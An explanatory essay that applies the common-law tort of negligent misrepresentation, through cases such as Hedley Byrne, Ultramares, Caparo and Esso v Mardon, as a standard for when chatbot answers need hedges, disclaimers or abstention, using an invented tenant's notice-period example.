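# Negligent misrepresentation as a standard for AI honesty and hedging

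## What negligent misrepresentation is and why it is applied to AI answers

Negligent misrepresentation is the legal wrong of carelessly making a false statement on which another person reasonably relies and so suffers loss. English lawyers also call it negligent misstatement. Courts developed it in disputes over statements made by people, including bank references, company accounts, house surveys and solicitors' letters. Chatbots now answer many of the questions that people used to take to professional advisers, and people who have to ask often cannot tell whether the answer is sound. The reason for trying these rules on AI is that judges have worked for more than a century on how careful a speaker must be when the listener is going to act on what she hears.

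In an invented case, a tenant who wants to move out of her flat asks a general-purpose chatbot how much notice she must give her landlord. The chatbot answers one month, without any warning, but the correct answer where she lives is two months. She gives one month's notice without checking, moves out, and loses $600 in rent for a month after she has left.

If she has a legal complaint, it is probably in tort. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a broken contract, for which a court can order one person to compensate another. Negligence is the tort that covers carelessness, but carelessness alone does not make anyone liable. The claimant must first show a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards her or a class of people that includes her. A person under that duty must then meet the standard of care, which is the care a reasonable person in that position would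 take. In the Privy Council's *The Mutual Life and Citizen's Assurance Company Limited v Clive Raleigh Evatt* (1970), an Australian appeal decided in London, Lord Diplock explained for the majority that this standard is objective. An adviser who did his honest best still falls short if people in that line of work generally do better. The standard also limits what a claimant can expect. For example, a banker who gives a reference need not make inquiries outside the bank, even if they would make the reference more reliable.

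The tenant's $600 is a pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to her property. I. M. Fitzgerald, in *Liability in Negligence for Statement*, recalls a contrasting example from the English judge Lord Denning, in which a mapmaker draws a sea chart carelessly and a ship sinks. The shipping company also loses money, but it does so because its ship was damaged, and older law already allowed a claim for that loss. Courts were much slower to compensate people who had lost only money. According to Schnurbusch (1985), in *Negligent Misrepresentation in Missouri*, most judges in American cases before 1922 evidently thought such losses less worthy of protection than physical ones.

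### Three grounds of liability for a false statement

A speaker can be liable for a false statement on three different grounds, and much confusion about AI honesty comes from running them together.

Deceit requires that the speaker did not honestly believe what he said. Negligence requires a lack of care, so a speaker who believed every word can still be at fault if a reasonable person in his position would have checked the statement or worded it differently. Warranty requires no fault, which lawyers call strict liability. A speaker who warrants a statement promises that it is true, and he must make good on that promise however honest and careful he was.

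If the company behind the tenant's chatbot knew that the one-month answer was wrong and did not correct it, that would point towards deceit. If the company did not know, but reasonable testing would have exposed the error, the question is whether it was negligent. If the company had guaranteed its answers on tenancy law, the tenant could rely on the guarantee and would not need to prove anything about testing.

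The distinction between negligence and warranty is easier to miss. In the Australian appeal, the two dissenting judges, out of five, stressed that there was "no question of warranty" in a case of this type. The adviser's only duty was to take reasonable care before he gave the advice. Advice can therefore be wrong, and cost the listener money, without the adviser breaching any duty. A standard for AI modelled on negligence would likewise allow for honest, careful errors.

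### From honesty to care

The House of Lords distinguished belief from care in *Derry v Peek* (1889). An Act of Parliament let the Plymouth, Devonport and District Tramways Company run its trams by animal power, or by steam if the Board of Trade, a government department, consented. In February 1883 the directors issued a prospectus inviting the public to buy shares. It said the company had "the right to use steam or mechanical motive power" but did not mention that steam required the Board's consent. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then refused consent for most of the line, the company failed, and Peek sued the directors for deceit.

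The directors testified that they had taken the consent for granted once Parliament had passed the Act. The trial judge believed them. The Court of Appeal still found them liable because they had no reasonable ground for their belief, but the House of Lords reversed that decision. Lord Herschell held that a claimant in deceit must prove fraud, which means making a false statement knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly, careless whether it is true or false. Making a false statement that one honestly believes on poor grounds is not fraud. He added that the lack of a reasonable basis may be evidence that the speaker never held the belief, and that a speaker who deliberately shuts his eyes to the facts lacks an honest belief.

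Lord Herschell reached this result "with some reluctance". He thought people who invite the public to invest have a moral duty to make sure their statements are accurate, and he saw a good case for turning part of that duty into law. He left that to Parliament, which soon made company directors liable for careless statements in a prospectus.

The gap remained for other speakers. English lawyers came to read *Derry v Peek* as ruling out damages for an honest but careless statement unless the parties had a contract or a fiduciary relationship, in which one person must act loyally for another, as a trustee does. Saul Schwartz explains in *Hedley Byrne and Pre-Contractual Misrepresentations* that even a listener who signed a contract because of a careless falsehood made during negotiations got no damages at common law unless the statement had become a term of the contract. The rule had some flexibility.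 *Negligent Misrepresentation*, a 1976 article in the McGill Law Journal, points to an English trial court that found a fiduciary relationship between a bank manager and a client.

American judges allowed such a claim sooner, in *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), which Schnurbusch recounts. A seller of beans hired a public weigher, who certified the weight knowing that the buyer would pay based on the certificate. The certified weight was off by 11,854 pounds. The buyer had no contract with the weigher, but New York's highest court allowed the claim because the whole purpose of the weighing was to guide the buyer's payment. Nine years later, the same court took a narrower view of liability in a case about auditors because it worried about how many people might sue.

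English law changed with *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, had placed orders for a client on terms that made the agency itself liable for the cost. It asked its bank to find out whether the client was financially sound. That bank asked the client's bank, Heller & Partners, which sent favourable references marked "without responsibility". The agency relied on them and lost £17,000. Its claim failed because of the disclaimer, but the House of Lords held that a speaker can owe a duty of care in giving information even without a contract or a fiduciary relationship, provided that a "special relationship" links speaker and listener.

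It is less clear how much the judges decided about banks in particular. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Steel and another v NRAM Limited* (2018), the House of Lords held that Heller would have owed a duty had it not disclaimed responsibility. On Fitzgerald's more cautious reading, written soon after the decision, three of the five judges doubted that a banker who gives a brief credit reference owes anything beyond honesty. Nobody disputes the wider principle that liability rests on what the Supreme Court calls an "assumption of responsibility", conduct by which a speaker is taken to have accepted responsibility to the listener for taking care over a statement. The court repeated this when the Playboy Club sued a bank over a reference, but added that judges may develop the principle further.

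### The elements of the tort

Most American courts start from section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. A Restatement is a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. It has no force of its own until a state's courts adopt it, as many have; the Tennessee courts, for instance, treat section 552 as their standard for this tort. An Arizona legal handbook sets out the text under the heading *Negligent Misrepresentation*. Broken into its parts, subsection (1) makes a speaker liable when:

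1. the speaker acts in the course of a business, profession or employment, or in another transaction in which the speaker has "a pecuniary interest", that is, money at stake;
2. the speaker supplies false information;
3. the information is for the guidance of others in their business transactions;
4. the speaker fails to exercise reasonable care or competence "in obtaining or communicating" it;
5. the others justifiably rely on it; and
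6. their reliance causes them pecuniary loss.

The fourth element matters most for how sure a chatbot should sound, because it covers carelessness in both obtaining information and communicating it. The tenant's chatbot may have produced the wrong figure because its developer trained it on poor material or gave it no way to look up local law, which would be a failure in obtaining information. But the figure might have been the best available guess, and the only fault might be that the chatbot presented it as settled fact. That would be a failure in communicating, which a warning could have fixed.

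For the fifth element, American courts usually speak of "justifiable" reliance, and courts elsewhere of "reasonable" reliance. In negligence cases, both mean that a sensible person in the same position would also have acted on the statement. In deceit cases, "reasonable" is the stricter word, and *A Wrong Turn in the Law of Deceit* (Gergen, 2018) argues that American courts came to use it in place of "justifiable" by accident. Judges then relied on it to dismiss most of the claims that students brought against lower-tier law schools over misleading employment statistics.

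Canadian courts require five things for a finding of negligent misrepresentation. The Supreme Court of Canada set them out in *Queen (D.J.) v. Cognos Inc* (1993), a case about what an employer says to a job candidate, and Alexi's *What is the test for a finding of negligent misrepresentation?* reproduces a later court's summary. There must be a duty of care arising from a special relationship. The statement must be untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The speaker must have made it negligently, the listener must have relied on it reasonably, and the reliance must have harmed the listener. English judges look for the same five things without numbering them, and they usually decide whether there was a duty of care by asking whether the speaker assumed responsibility. The word "misleading" usefully extends the second requirement to true statements that give the listener the wrong idea. If a chatbot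 told the tenant "many tenants give one month", the statement might be true and could still mislead her.

American states differ on the details. Arizona's courts do not require a contract or a special relationship to find a duty. The Tennessee Supreme Court has held that the tort is not limited to professionals and others who supply information for a living. In Florida, the opinion in *Reimsnyder v. Southtrust Bank, NA* quotes the official comment on section 552, under which the rule applies only to a defendant with a pecuniary interest in the transaction. A free answer can still fall within the tort. Under English law, a bank can owe a duty of care for a reference even if the recipient paid nothing for it, because giving references is part of the bank's business.

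Section 552 also has two limits that bear on chatbots. First, it concerns guidance in business transactions, and a tenant leaving her home is not obviously engaged in one. Claimants have tested this limit. In a case reported on FindLaw, an Iowa student lost a basketball scholarship because he did not meet the eligibility rules, and sued his school district under section 552(1) over the advice he had received at school. Second, the section covers only financial loss. If a chatbot misstates a drug dose and the user falls ill, other rules apply, chiefly section 311 of the same Restatement, which covers false information that leads to physical harm. The revision now under way keeps this division. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* has a volume on economic harm, which includes negligent misrepresentation, and The ALI Adviser's *Torts* lists a separate volume on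 physical and emotional harm.

### What a chatbot can do when it may be wrong

In *Hedley Byrne*, Lord Reid described three choices open to a reasonable person who knows that someone is trusting his skill and judgment. He can decline to answer. He can answer but say clearly that he accepts no responsibility, or that he has not given the question the thought a careful answer would need. Or he can answer without such a qualification, in which case he accepts some responsibility for taking care.

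Each course has a counterpart in discussions of language models, the programs behind chatbots, which generate text by predicting what is likely to come next. Declining to answer is called abstention, as in "I don't know the notice period where you live." Lord Reid's second course covers two different things, disclaimers and hedges. A disclaimer is a general notice that the speaker does not vouch for its statements or accept liability for them, such as a line under the chat window telling users that the system can make mistakes. A hedge is wording within an answer that signals some doubt about a particular claim, as in "Probably one month, but some places require two." A hedge can show the tenant which answer to doubt, but a disclaimer cannot, because it is the same under every answer. The tenant's chatbot took the third course and simply answered.

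Its answer was also a hallucination, a plausible false statement generated by a language model. The term applies regardless of fault, whether the error would have occurred despite every reasonable precaution or was the predictable result of skipping one.

Whether a hedge was due depends on how likely the answer was to be wrong. A useful concept here is calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about notice periods and states 80% confidence in each answer. If 80 of the answers are true, it is calibrated. If only 60 are true, it is overconfident, and if 95 are true, it is underconfident. Even the calibrated chatbot gives 20 false answers, so one tenant's bad experience proves nothing about calibration, which can only be measured over many answers. Calibration also doesn't protect her unless the chatbot conveys its confidence to her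 in some form. A model may internally assign "one month" a probability of 60% but state it to her without a hedge.

### A company's liability and a speaker's duty

An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot owe a duty of care, and it has no money to pay damages. The doctrine can therefore be relevant to AI in two ways.

One is the ordinary legal use, in which a court decides whether a company must pay. The defendant may be the developer that built the model, the deployer that offered it to users, or a company that did both. A Canadian tribunal applied the standard this way in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), when it ordered the airline to compensate a passenger for a false statement by the chatbot on its website.

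The other use treats the doctrine as a moral standard for how the system itself should speak, regardless of who pays damages, or whether anyone does. The judges left room for this by distinguishing moral duties from legal ones. Lord Herschell believed that the tramway directors had a moral duty of care even as he denied that they had a legal one. Lord Reid and Lord Morris, dissenting in the Australian appeal, also began with the moral duty. They reasoned that a businessman who gives considered advice without any warning, knowing that the inquirer will act on it, takes on a moral obligation to use some care, and that the court's job is to "translate his moral obligation into a legal obligation". The majority refused to impose a legal obligation on an adviser who was not in the business of giving such advice and had not claimed the skill to give it.

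Negligence suits both uses better than deceit does. Deceit depends on what the speaker believed, but nobody at the chatbot company had any belief about this tenant's notice period, and philosophers dispute whether the model itself has beliefs. Negligence avoids this difficulty because its standard of care is objective. It depends on what a reasonable developer would have tested, or what a careful speaker with the same information would have said.

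The two uses can lead to different verdicts on the same answer. A court might reject the tenant's claim because of a disclaimer under the chat window, or because she ought to have checked the answer, even if the chatbot should have told her that notice periods vary from place to place.

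## Court decisions on when a listener may rely without checking

Judges have often had to decide whether someone in the tenant's position should have checked. They usually consider this along with the prior question of whether the speaker owed that listener any care. The questions are connected because a speaker who can see that a listener will act without checking has more reason to be careful.

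### To whom a speaker owes care

The bean weighers in *Glanzer v. Shepard* knew who would rely on their certificate. In July 1918 the seller wrote to tell them that it had sold the beans to Glanzer Brothers, and asked them to arrange the weighing with the buyers directly. The weighers sent one copy of the certificate to the seller, who paid for the weighing, and another to the buyers, who used it to settle the price and overpaid by $1,261.26. Writing for the court, Cardozo (1922) called the buyers' use of the certificate the "end and aim of the transaction". He contrasted it with a casual reply given out of friendliness, where the listener may have to bear the risk of a mistake.

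The buyers in *Glanzer v. Shepard* could have weighed the beans themselves, but a public weigher's certificate is meant to spare the buyer from doing so. According to Page's lower-court opinion in the case, they left the beans in a warehouse for about five months and then asked the same weighers to weigh them again. Cardozo did not hold the delay against them.

*Ultramares*, nine years later, concerned a reader unknown to the speaker. Touche, Niven & Co. audited Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer that ran on borrowed money. The auditors knew that Stern would show the certified balance sheet to banks and other lenders, and gave it 32 numbered copies, but nobody told them which lenders would see one. The balance sheet showed a net worth of just over $1 million, but the company was insolvent. An employee had entered about $707,000 of invented sales in the ledger, and the auditors' junior accountant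 included the entry in his total without checking the invoices. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on one of the copies when it lent Stern money, and lost heavily when Stern went bankrupt. A jury awarded it $187,576.

Cardozo (1931), in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, accepted that the jury could find the audit careless but overturned the award for negligence. He wrote that if accountants were liable for careless slips, they could face "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". In *Glanzer*, the certificate was for one known buyer to use in making one known payment, whereas Stern, the audited company, might show its balance sheet to anyone, for a loan of any size, at any time until the next audit.

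Cardozo still sent the deceit claim against the auditors back for a new trial. They had certified, as something they knew, that the balance sheet agreed with the company's books, and a jury might find that they had never looked. "Fraud includes the pretense of knowledge when knowledge there is none," he wrote. This is the nearest the older cases come to a rule about confidence: a speaker who certifies something as known, without knowing it, can be liable to more people than one who gives an honest but careless opinion.

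Cardozo also touched on an economic argument. If auditors owed a duty of care to every lender who saw their certificate, then a company that insured the title to a piece of land would owe one to everyone who bid for the land at auction, and the bidders would benefit from the policy without paying for it. Information is expensive to produce and costs almost nothing to pass on, so its producer can seldom charge everyone who uses it. Suppose the auditors expected claims to cost them $500 if only Stern could sue and $10,000 if every lender could. They could recover the $10,000 only by charging Stern, which might then buy a less thorough audit or none, and lenders could end up with less information than before.

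The argument has a weakness in Stern's own case. Ultramares refused to lend without a certified balance sheet, so Stern was largely buying lenders' confidence and might well have paid more for it. The argument also barely covers the lenders' losses. Auditors who are never liable for those losses have too little reason to spend more time checking invoices.

English law reached a similar position when the House of Lords decided *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo began buying shares in Fidelity a few days before Fidelity published its annual accounts, and then bought enough to take it over. The accounts showed a pre-tax profit of £1.3 million, but Fidelity had lost more than £400,000, according to E-Law Resources' *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman*. Caparo sued the auditors. The judges assumed its allegations were true and decided only whether the auditors owed it a duty of care.

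Caparo had a better argument than the lender in *Ultramares*. Once it held shares, it belonged to the group for whom the law required the auditors to report, and the Court of Appeal thought that was enough. The House of Lords disagreed because Parliament required audits so that shareholders could use their powers as a body at the company's general meeting, not so that any one shareholder could decide whether to buy more shares. A speaker was liable for a careless statement only to a known recipient who relied on it for a specific purpose the speaker knew about. On this reasoning, someone who asks a chatbot for a short story about a tenancy, and then uses the story's notice period for her own flat, has the same problem as Caparo, because she relied on the statement for a purpose other than the one it was written for.

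In *Caparo*, Lord Bridge preferred judges to move in small steps from situations that earlier cases had settled. He thought the closeness of the parties and the fairness of imposing liability were too vague to work as tests. For years afterwards lawyers read the case as laying down a three-part test of foreseeable harm, sufficient closeness and fairness, but the UK Supreme Court has since explained that this was a misreading. A claim over a chatbot's answer would therefore depend heavily on which settled situation it most resembled.

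American states differ on which listeners can hold a speaker liable. Section 552(2) of the Restatement limits liability to a person, or one of "a limited group of persons", whom the speaker means to guide or knows that the recipient means to guide. That person must also have relied on the information in the transaction the speaker had in mind, or one much like it. Gergen (2011), in *Negligent Misrepresentation as Contract*, cites a 1998 survey of accountants' liability in which 18 of 36 states professed to follow this rule. Another 13 required a contract or something close to one, and New York, the leading example, still requires direct contact between the supplier of the information and the person who relied on it. In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Company* (1992), the California Supreme Court said that judges and commentators had debated the issue ever since *Ultramares*.

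Many American courts start from the economic loss rule, which in its broad form bars recovery in tort for a purely financial loss caused by negligence. Negligent misrepresentation is an exception, but there are so many others that Farnsworth (2016), in *The Economic Loss Rule*, considers the broad form useless. Farnsworth, who was then drafting the new Restatement on economic harm, prefers a narrower rule that excludes tort claims for financial loss caused by carelessness in negotiating or performing a contract. He gives two good reasons for limiting liability. People who have a contract, or could easily make one, should use it to decide who bears the risk, and no defendant should face liability without a foreseeable end.

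The narrower rule could still hurt a chatbot's users. Someone who has accepted the company's terms of service may have a contract with the company, and a court might limit her to a claim under that contract, which the company wrote. She would do better if the court treated the company like a professional adviser, since clients can sue their own lawyers and accountants in tort.

### When failing to check defeats a claim

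Even when the speaker owed the claimant a duty of care, the claimant must still show that relying on the statement was reasonable. Two British decisions, one about a house buyer and one about a bank, show how much checking judges expect.

Mrs Smith applied to a building society, the Abbey National, for a mortgage to buy a modest house in Norwich. The law required the lender to obtain a valuation. She paid it a fee of £36.89, and it hired a firm of surveyors. It sent her a copy of their report, which valued the house at £16,500 and said it needed no essential repairs. She bought the house for £18,000 without a survey of her own. Eighteen months later, bricks from the chimneys fell through the roof. The surveyor had noticed that someone had removed the first-floor chimney breasts, but he had not checked whether anything still supported the chimneys above.

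In *Smith v Eric S Bush*, the House of Lords held that the surveyors owed the buyer a duty of care and refused to let a disclaimer protect them. The Estates Gazette's report of the case shows how much the judges relied on evidence of what buyers do. Surveyors knew that about 90% of buyers relied on the lender's valuation. In an earlier case, a judge had found that fewer than 15% of buyers had an independent survey, based mostly on evidence from the Abbey National's chief surveyor. Buyers also had good reasons to rely on the lender's valuation. They had already paid for one inspection, so a second would mean paying twice for much the same service, and they would lose both fees if the sale fell through. A buyer could also sensibly assume that a lender would choose a competent valuer to protect its own money.

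In 1975 a building society's standard documents plainly warned two buyers, Mr and Mrs Yianni, to commission their own survey. The valuers were still liable because, as isurv's summary of *Yianni v Edwin Evans & Sons* explains, the evidence showed that 90% of buyers did not do so. Buyers could still reasonably rely on the valuation without checking it, since almost nobody followed the warning and the valuers knew that.

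Lord Justice Gibson raised a serious objection to this kind of reasoning in a Northern Irish case that Lord Griffiths discussed in *Smith*. He argued that people's habitual failure to protect themselves cannot by itself impose a legal duty on someone who never agreed to it. Lord Griffiths answered by keeping the duty narrow. Where the speaker did not give the advice for the listener's use, Lord Griffiths required a high probability that an identifiable person would act on it. The valuers owed a duty of care to this buyer, but not to anyone who bought the house from her, and the sum at stake could not exceed the value of a modest house.

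The fee mattered too, because it removes most of the free-rider problem in *Ultramares*. Every buyer who relied on a valuation had paid towards it, so valuers could insure themselves and spread the cost over all buyers. The Abbey National had begun to offer a version of the report for which the valuer accepted liability. It cost an extra £100 for a £20,000 house, although the valuer did no more work, and few buyers took it. Lord Griffiths doubted that insurance would add nearly that much.

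A low fee did not excuse careless work either. Lord Templeman adopted an earlier judge's description of the valuer's task as a visit of about half an hour, without lifting carpets. But a valuer who saw a specific sign of trouble had to follow it up, even if a job priced for half an hour then took two hours. A chatbot that answers for a fraction of a cent could similarly be excused for a shallow search, but hardly for ignoring a warning sign, such as two retrieved pages that give different notice periods.

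The judges in *Smith* left open whether the duty would cover blocks of flats, industrial property and very expensive houses, where a prudent buyer might be expected to pay for a survey. In 2011 the Court of Appeal refused to extend the duty to Mr Scullion, who had bought a flat to let. According to Maitland Chambers' summary of *Emmet Thomas Scullion v Bank Of Scotland Plc (T/A Colleys)*, there was no inherent likelihood that such a buyer would rely on the lender's valuation rather than get his own. Mondaq's *Scullion v Colleys* points out that the court had no clear evidence to the contrary about either this buyer or the industry. Figures on how often people check can therefore decide whether there is a duty, and a claimant who lacks them may lose.

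In the bank's case, *Steel v NRAM*, a borrower had agreed with its lender, Northern Rock, to repay £495,000 so that it could sell one unit of a business park free of the mortgage. Northern Rock was to keep its security over the other two. On the evening before the sale, the borrower's solicitor, Jane Steel, emailed Northern Rock that "the whole loan is being paid off" and attached documents releasing all three units, an error she could never explain. The manager with authority to approve the release forwarded her email one minute after receiving it, without looking at the file, and Northern Rock signed the documents on the morning of the sale. When the borrower later went into liquidation, the mistake cost the lender almost £370,000.

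A majority of the Scottish appeal judges had found Steel liable because she was a solicitor writing within her expertise, was pressing for a quick answer, and knew that Northern Rock had no solicitor of its own. The UK Supreme Court unanimously restored the trial judge's decision in her favour. Northern Rock had negotiated the deal and had the terms in its own file. Lord Wilson could find no case in which a speaker had assumed responsibility for a careless statement about a fact wholly within the listener's knowledge. The court held that it was unreasonable for a commercial lender to rely on the email without checking, and that Steel reasonably did not foresee that it would. Lord Wilson called her carelessness gross, but she was not liable because she owed the lender no duty.

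The difficulty of checking explains much of the contrast. Mrs Smith would have had to hire another surveyor, while Northern Rock only had to open a file. But the difficulty also depends on what the listener knows. The tenant might find the right notice period on an official web page in two minutes, provided she knows that the page exists and covers her kind of tenancy. If she doesn't, her realistic alternative is a lawyer, who may charge more than the $600 at stake. A letting agent who asked the same question would know where to look, and a judge would expect him to check.

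Whether a listener already had the correct information is harder to weigh when the speaker is a chatbot. Suppose the tenant uploads her lease, and the chatbot tells her that it requires one month's notice when clause 14 says two. She had the correct answer, as Northern Rock did, but she asked because she found the lease hard to read, whereas Northern Rock understood its own agreement. *Steel* therefore counts much less strongly against her than against a property company that relies on the chatbot without reading clause 14, against which it counts strongly.

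The speaker's knowledge of the listener's habits matters because the duty depends on what the speaker should have foreseen. Lord Oliver said in *Caparo* that liability usually requires the speaker to know that the listener will act without independent inquiry. Steel expected lenders to check her requests, whereas the valuers in *Smith* knew that buyers did not check their valuations. If a chatbot company studies its users and finds that most of them act on answers without checking, it is closer to the valuers, and this knowledge weakens its legal position.

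### When the listener was careless too

Under older American law, a listener who was negligent in relying on a careless statement recovered nothing. Section 552A of the Restatement contains this rule. A Washington court applied it in 1993 to a buyer who had trusted a seller's statements about the legal uses of a piece of land, although the buyer's own lawyer had advised him to investigate.

Most states now compare the fault of the two sides in ordinary negligence cases and reduce the damages accordingly. In *ESCA Corp. v. KPMG Peat Marwick*, the Washington Supreme Court applied that approach to negligent misrepresentation (Johnson, 1998). The accounting firm KPMG had audited a software company, ESCA, and wrongly counted a conditional order worth about $2.5 million. Its audit showed earnings of more than $1.4 million when ESCA had lost over $1 million. Seattle-First National Bank renewed ESCA's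 loans after reading the audit and eventually lost $5 million.

The bank had been careless as well. Just before the renewal, ESCA sent it new figures showing a large loss and a breach of the loan's terms. The bank waived the breach, put ESCA on its watch list, and then lent it more money. The jury found that the bank was justified in relying on the final audit but was 60% responsible for its own loss. KPMG argued that the two findings contradicted each other. Justice Johnson replied that KPMG had confused the right to recover with the amount. Justified reliance gave the bank a claim, and its other mistakes reduced the damages by 60%.

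Suppose the tenant reasonably believed the chatbot, but a week later she left unopened a letter from her landlord saying that she owed two months' notice. If a jury put 60% of the fault on her, she would recover $240 of her $600. If her only fault was failing to check the chatbot's answer, she may recover nothing. The court in *ESCA* expressly left open whether negligence in relying still defeats a claim entirely. It also rejected the bank's claim over an earlier draft of the audit, partly because reliance on a document marked as a preliminary draft was unjustified as a matter of law, and it refused to consider dividing that loss. So even in a state that compares fault, failing to check can still defeat the whole claim instead of reducing it.

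### Information sold to the public

Publishers have more protection than auditors or valuers. *Ultramares* cited a case in which a company that supplied market news by ticker, a telegraphic printer, was held not liable to a broker's customer for a careless report. Cardozo thought that if the ticker company were liable, courts would soon hold newspapers liable too.

A New York City court applied the same thinking to an early online service in *Daniel v Dow Jones* (1987). Daniel subscribed to a computerised news service and invested after reading a report about a Canadian company. The report gave prices without saying they were in Canadian dollars. The court dismissed the claim. Daniel had paid for the service and used it interactively, but so had thousands of others, and the court saw no closer relationship between him and Dow Jones than between a newspaper and its reader. The court also relied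 on the constitutional protection of the press.

In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Winters picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, which had neither written nor edited it. The federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product under strict liability law, and that a publisher has no duty to investigate whether what it publishes is accurate. The Winters argued that the publisher should at least have printed a warning, but the court answered that the publisher could not know what to warn about without first investigating the text, which it had no duty to do. The court worried that liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. Fear of unlimited financial claims cannot explain the decision, because the Winters suffered bodily harm.

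The *Winter* court had to distinguish earlier cases about aeronautical charts to reach that result. In a 1981 case, every figure on a chart for landing at Las Vegas was correct, but the chart drew two views of the approach to different scales and could mislead a pilot who glanced at it. In a 1985 case, the chart maker was liable even though the error began in the government procedure that its chart depicted. The *Winter* court compared such charts to a compass because both are technical tools that people use mechanically, whereas a book about how to use a compass is expression. This distinction is hard to apply to the mushroom guide, because the Winters used it much as a pilot uses a chart, to identify what was in front of them.

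In Gergen's case, a Google program misdated an old news article. Shortly after midnight on a Sunday in September 2008, someone opened an article on a Florida newspaper's website about United Airlines' 2002 bankruptcy. That one click put the article on the site's list of most-viewed stories, where the program found it. The article had no date, so the program used the one at the top of the web page, 6 September 2008. On Monday an employee of an investment newsletter found the article in a search and, without reading all of it, sent a summary to Bloomberg, which published the news without checking it. United's shares fell from $12.30 to about $3 in 37 minutes. Trading resumed at $10.92 after United denied the report.

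Gergen is clear that nobody was legally liable to the investors who had sold. The usual reasons are economic. The buyers gained much of what the sellers lost, so the loss to society was far smaller than the sum of the claims. Working out who had relied on what would have been expensive and prone to error, and no firm could have estimated or insured against the total in advance. Gergen thinks the usual account leaves out a simpler reason. A speaker owes care when he appears to invite the listener to rely on what he says, as if to say, "I want you to be able to rely on this." Google had not invited anyone to trade on the date its program supplied.

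The program's mistake resembles a hallucination because it filled a gap with a plausible value and displayed the result like any other. Gergen concedes that a doctrine about invited reliance fits badly when machines produce information and people or other machines act on it without much thought. He would allow a separate negligence rule to protect especially vulnerable people from clearly unreasonable conduct.

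### Is a chatbot's answer more like a book or a consultation?

The first argument for treating a model like a book is scale. A developer releases one model to the whole public, as a publisher releases one edition, and cannot check each answer before someone reads it. No employee reads the tenant's question, so nobody at the company knows of her as the weighers knew of Glanzer Brothers. Daniel's service was also interactive, and he also paid for it, but neither fact helped his claim. A developer that feared a lawsuit over every error might also refuse to discuss tenancies, medicines or mushrooms at all. A similar fear influenced the court in *Winter*.

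Unlike a published book, the chatbot's answer was written for one reader with a stated purpose. The tenant had said that she was moving out and wanted to know how much notice to give, and the answer went only to her. That supplies the known recipient and specific purpose that were missing in *Caparo*, at least if the company counts as knowing what its system receives. A passage by Lord Denning, which Lord Templeman quoted in *Smith*, gives some support for that view, because it bases the duty on what the speaker "knows, or ought to know" about the people who will act on the statement. A company that builds a system to answer personal questions ought to know that people will act on the answers. *Winter* is also weaker authority for a developer than it first appears, because Putnam had only distributed other people's words, whereas the developer's own system produces the answer.

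In deciding who is owed care, the stronger comparison for a personalised answer is with a consultation. The court in *Ultramares* feared liability to unknown readers for unknown sums. A chatbot company, however, can count its users, charge them and limit what it offers to answer. Its exposure may still be very large, because one flaw in a model can produce the same wrong answer for everyone who asks. If 50,000 tenants each lost $600, the total would be $30 million. But an insurer could estimate that sum from the number of users and the kind of question, while nobody could have made such an estimate for Stern's balance sheet.

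The comparison weakens as the exchange becomes less personal. A question such as "What is a notice period?" gets much the same reply whoever asks, and the reply resembles an encyclopedia entry. On Gergen's approach, how the company presents the system would also matter, because a service sold as a tenancy adviser invites reliance that a general writing assistant may not. A consultation is also for the person who asked. If the tenant posts the chatbot's answer on a neighbourhood forum and another tenant acts on it, the second tenant is in the position of Stern's lender, a stranger relying on information that its supplier prepared for someone else.

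## Court decisions on opinions, hedges and disclaimers

Suppose the chatbot had told the tenant "I think it's one month" instead of "one month". The company could argue that this was only an opinion, and an opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. Sellers and companies have made this argument for well over a century. Judges agree that "I think" signals some doubt, but they also ask what the listener would assume the speaker had done before forming the opinion.

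### When a forecast implies facts

In 1961 the oil company Esso found a site for a petrol station on a busy street in Southport, England, and forecast sales of 200,000 gallons a year. The planning authority then made Esso build the station with the pumps behind the showroom, where passing drivers could not see them, but Esso did not revise its forecast. In 1963 its local manager, who had forty years' experience in the petrol trade, told a prospective tenant, Philip Mardon, that the station would sell 200,000 gallons in its third year. Mardon thought 100,000 to 150,000 more realistic, but he deferred to the manager's experience and took a three-year tenancy. The station sold 58,375 gallons in the first year, 83,306 in the second and 86,502 in the third. Mardon lost the £6,270 he had put into the business and ran up an overdraft of £7,774.

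Esso sued Mardon for possession of the station and for unpaid petrol bills, and he counterclaimed over the forecast. Esso's lawyer cited a 1927 appeal from New Zealand about a farmer who had sold land after saying it would support 2,000 sheep. The judges in that case treated the figure as mere opinion and rejected the buyers' complaint. But nobody had ever used the land as a sheep farm, so the buyers could judge its capacity about as well as the seller.

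Mardon was in a much weaker position than those buyers. Lord Denning pointed out in the Court of Appeal's *Esso Petroleum Company Limited v. Philip Lionel Mardon* (1976) that Esso knew the town's traffic and the sales of comparable stations. Lord Justice Shaw relied on Lord Justice Bowen's 1884 judgment about a seller who had called the occupier of a property "a most desirable tenant". Bowen explained that when the person giving an opinion knows the facts better than the other side, he "impliedly states that he knows facts which justify his opinion".

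All three judges held Esso liable because it had prepared its forecast carelessly, not because sales fell short of 200,000 gallons. Lord Justice Ormrod said that Esso would not have been liable if a new traffic scheme or a rival station across the street had caused the shortfall. The judges found both breach of warranty and negligence, and the two grounds nearly coincide here because Esso had warranted only that it had taken care over the forecast. Since Esso had not guaranteed the sales themselves, Mardon could not claim the profits of a 200,000-gallon station. He could claim only compensation that would put him where he would have been without the tenancy.

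Esso's forecast was reasonable in 1961, but it was careless to repeat it after the planning decision had undermined it. A chatbot can make the same mistake if it was trained before the legislature changed the notice period for tenants and nothing prompts it to check whether the old figure still applies. Mardon's own guess was closer to the truth than Esso's, but he abandoned it because the other figure came from Esso. A tenant who half remembers that she owes two months' notice might likewise defer to a chatbot's fluent answer.

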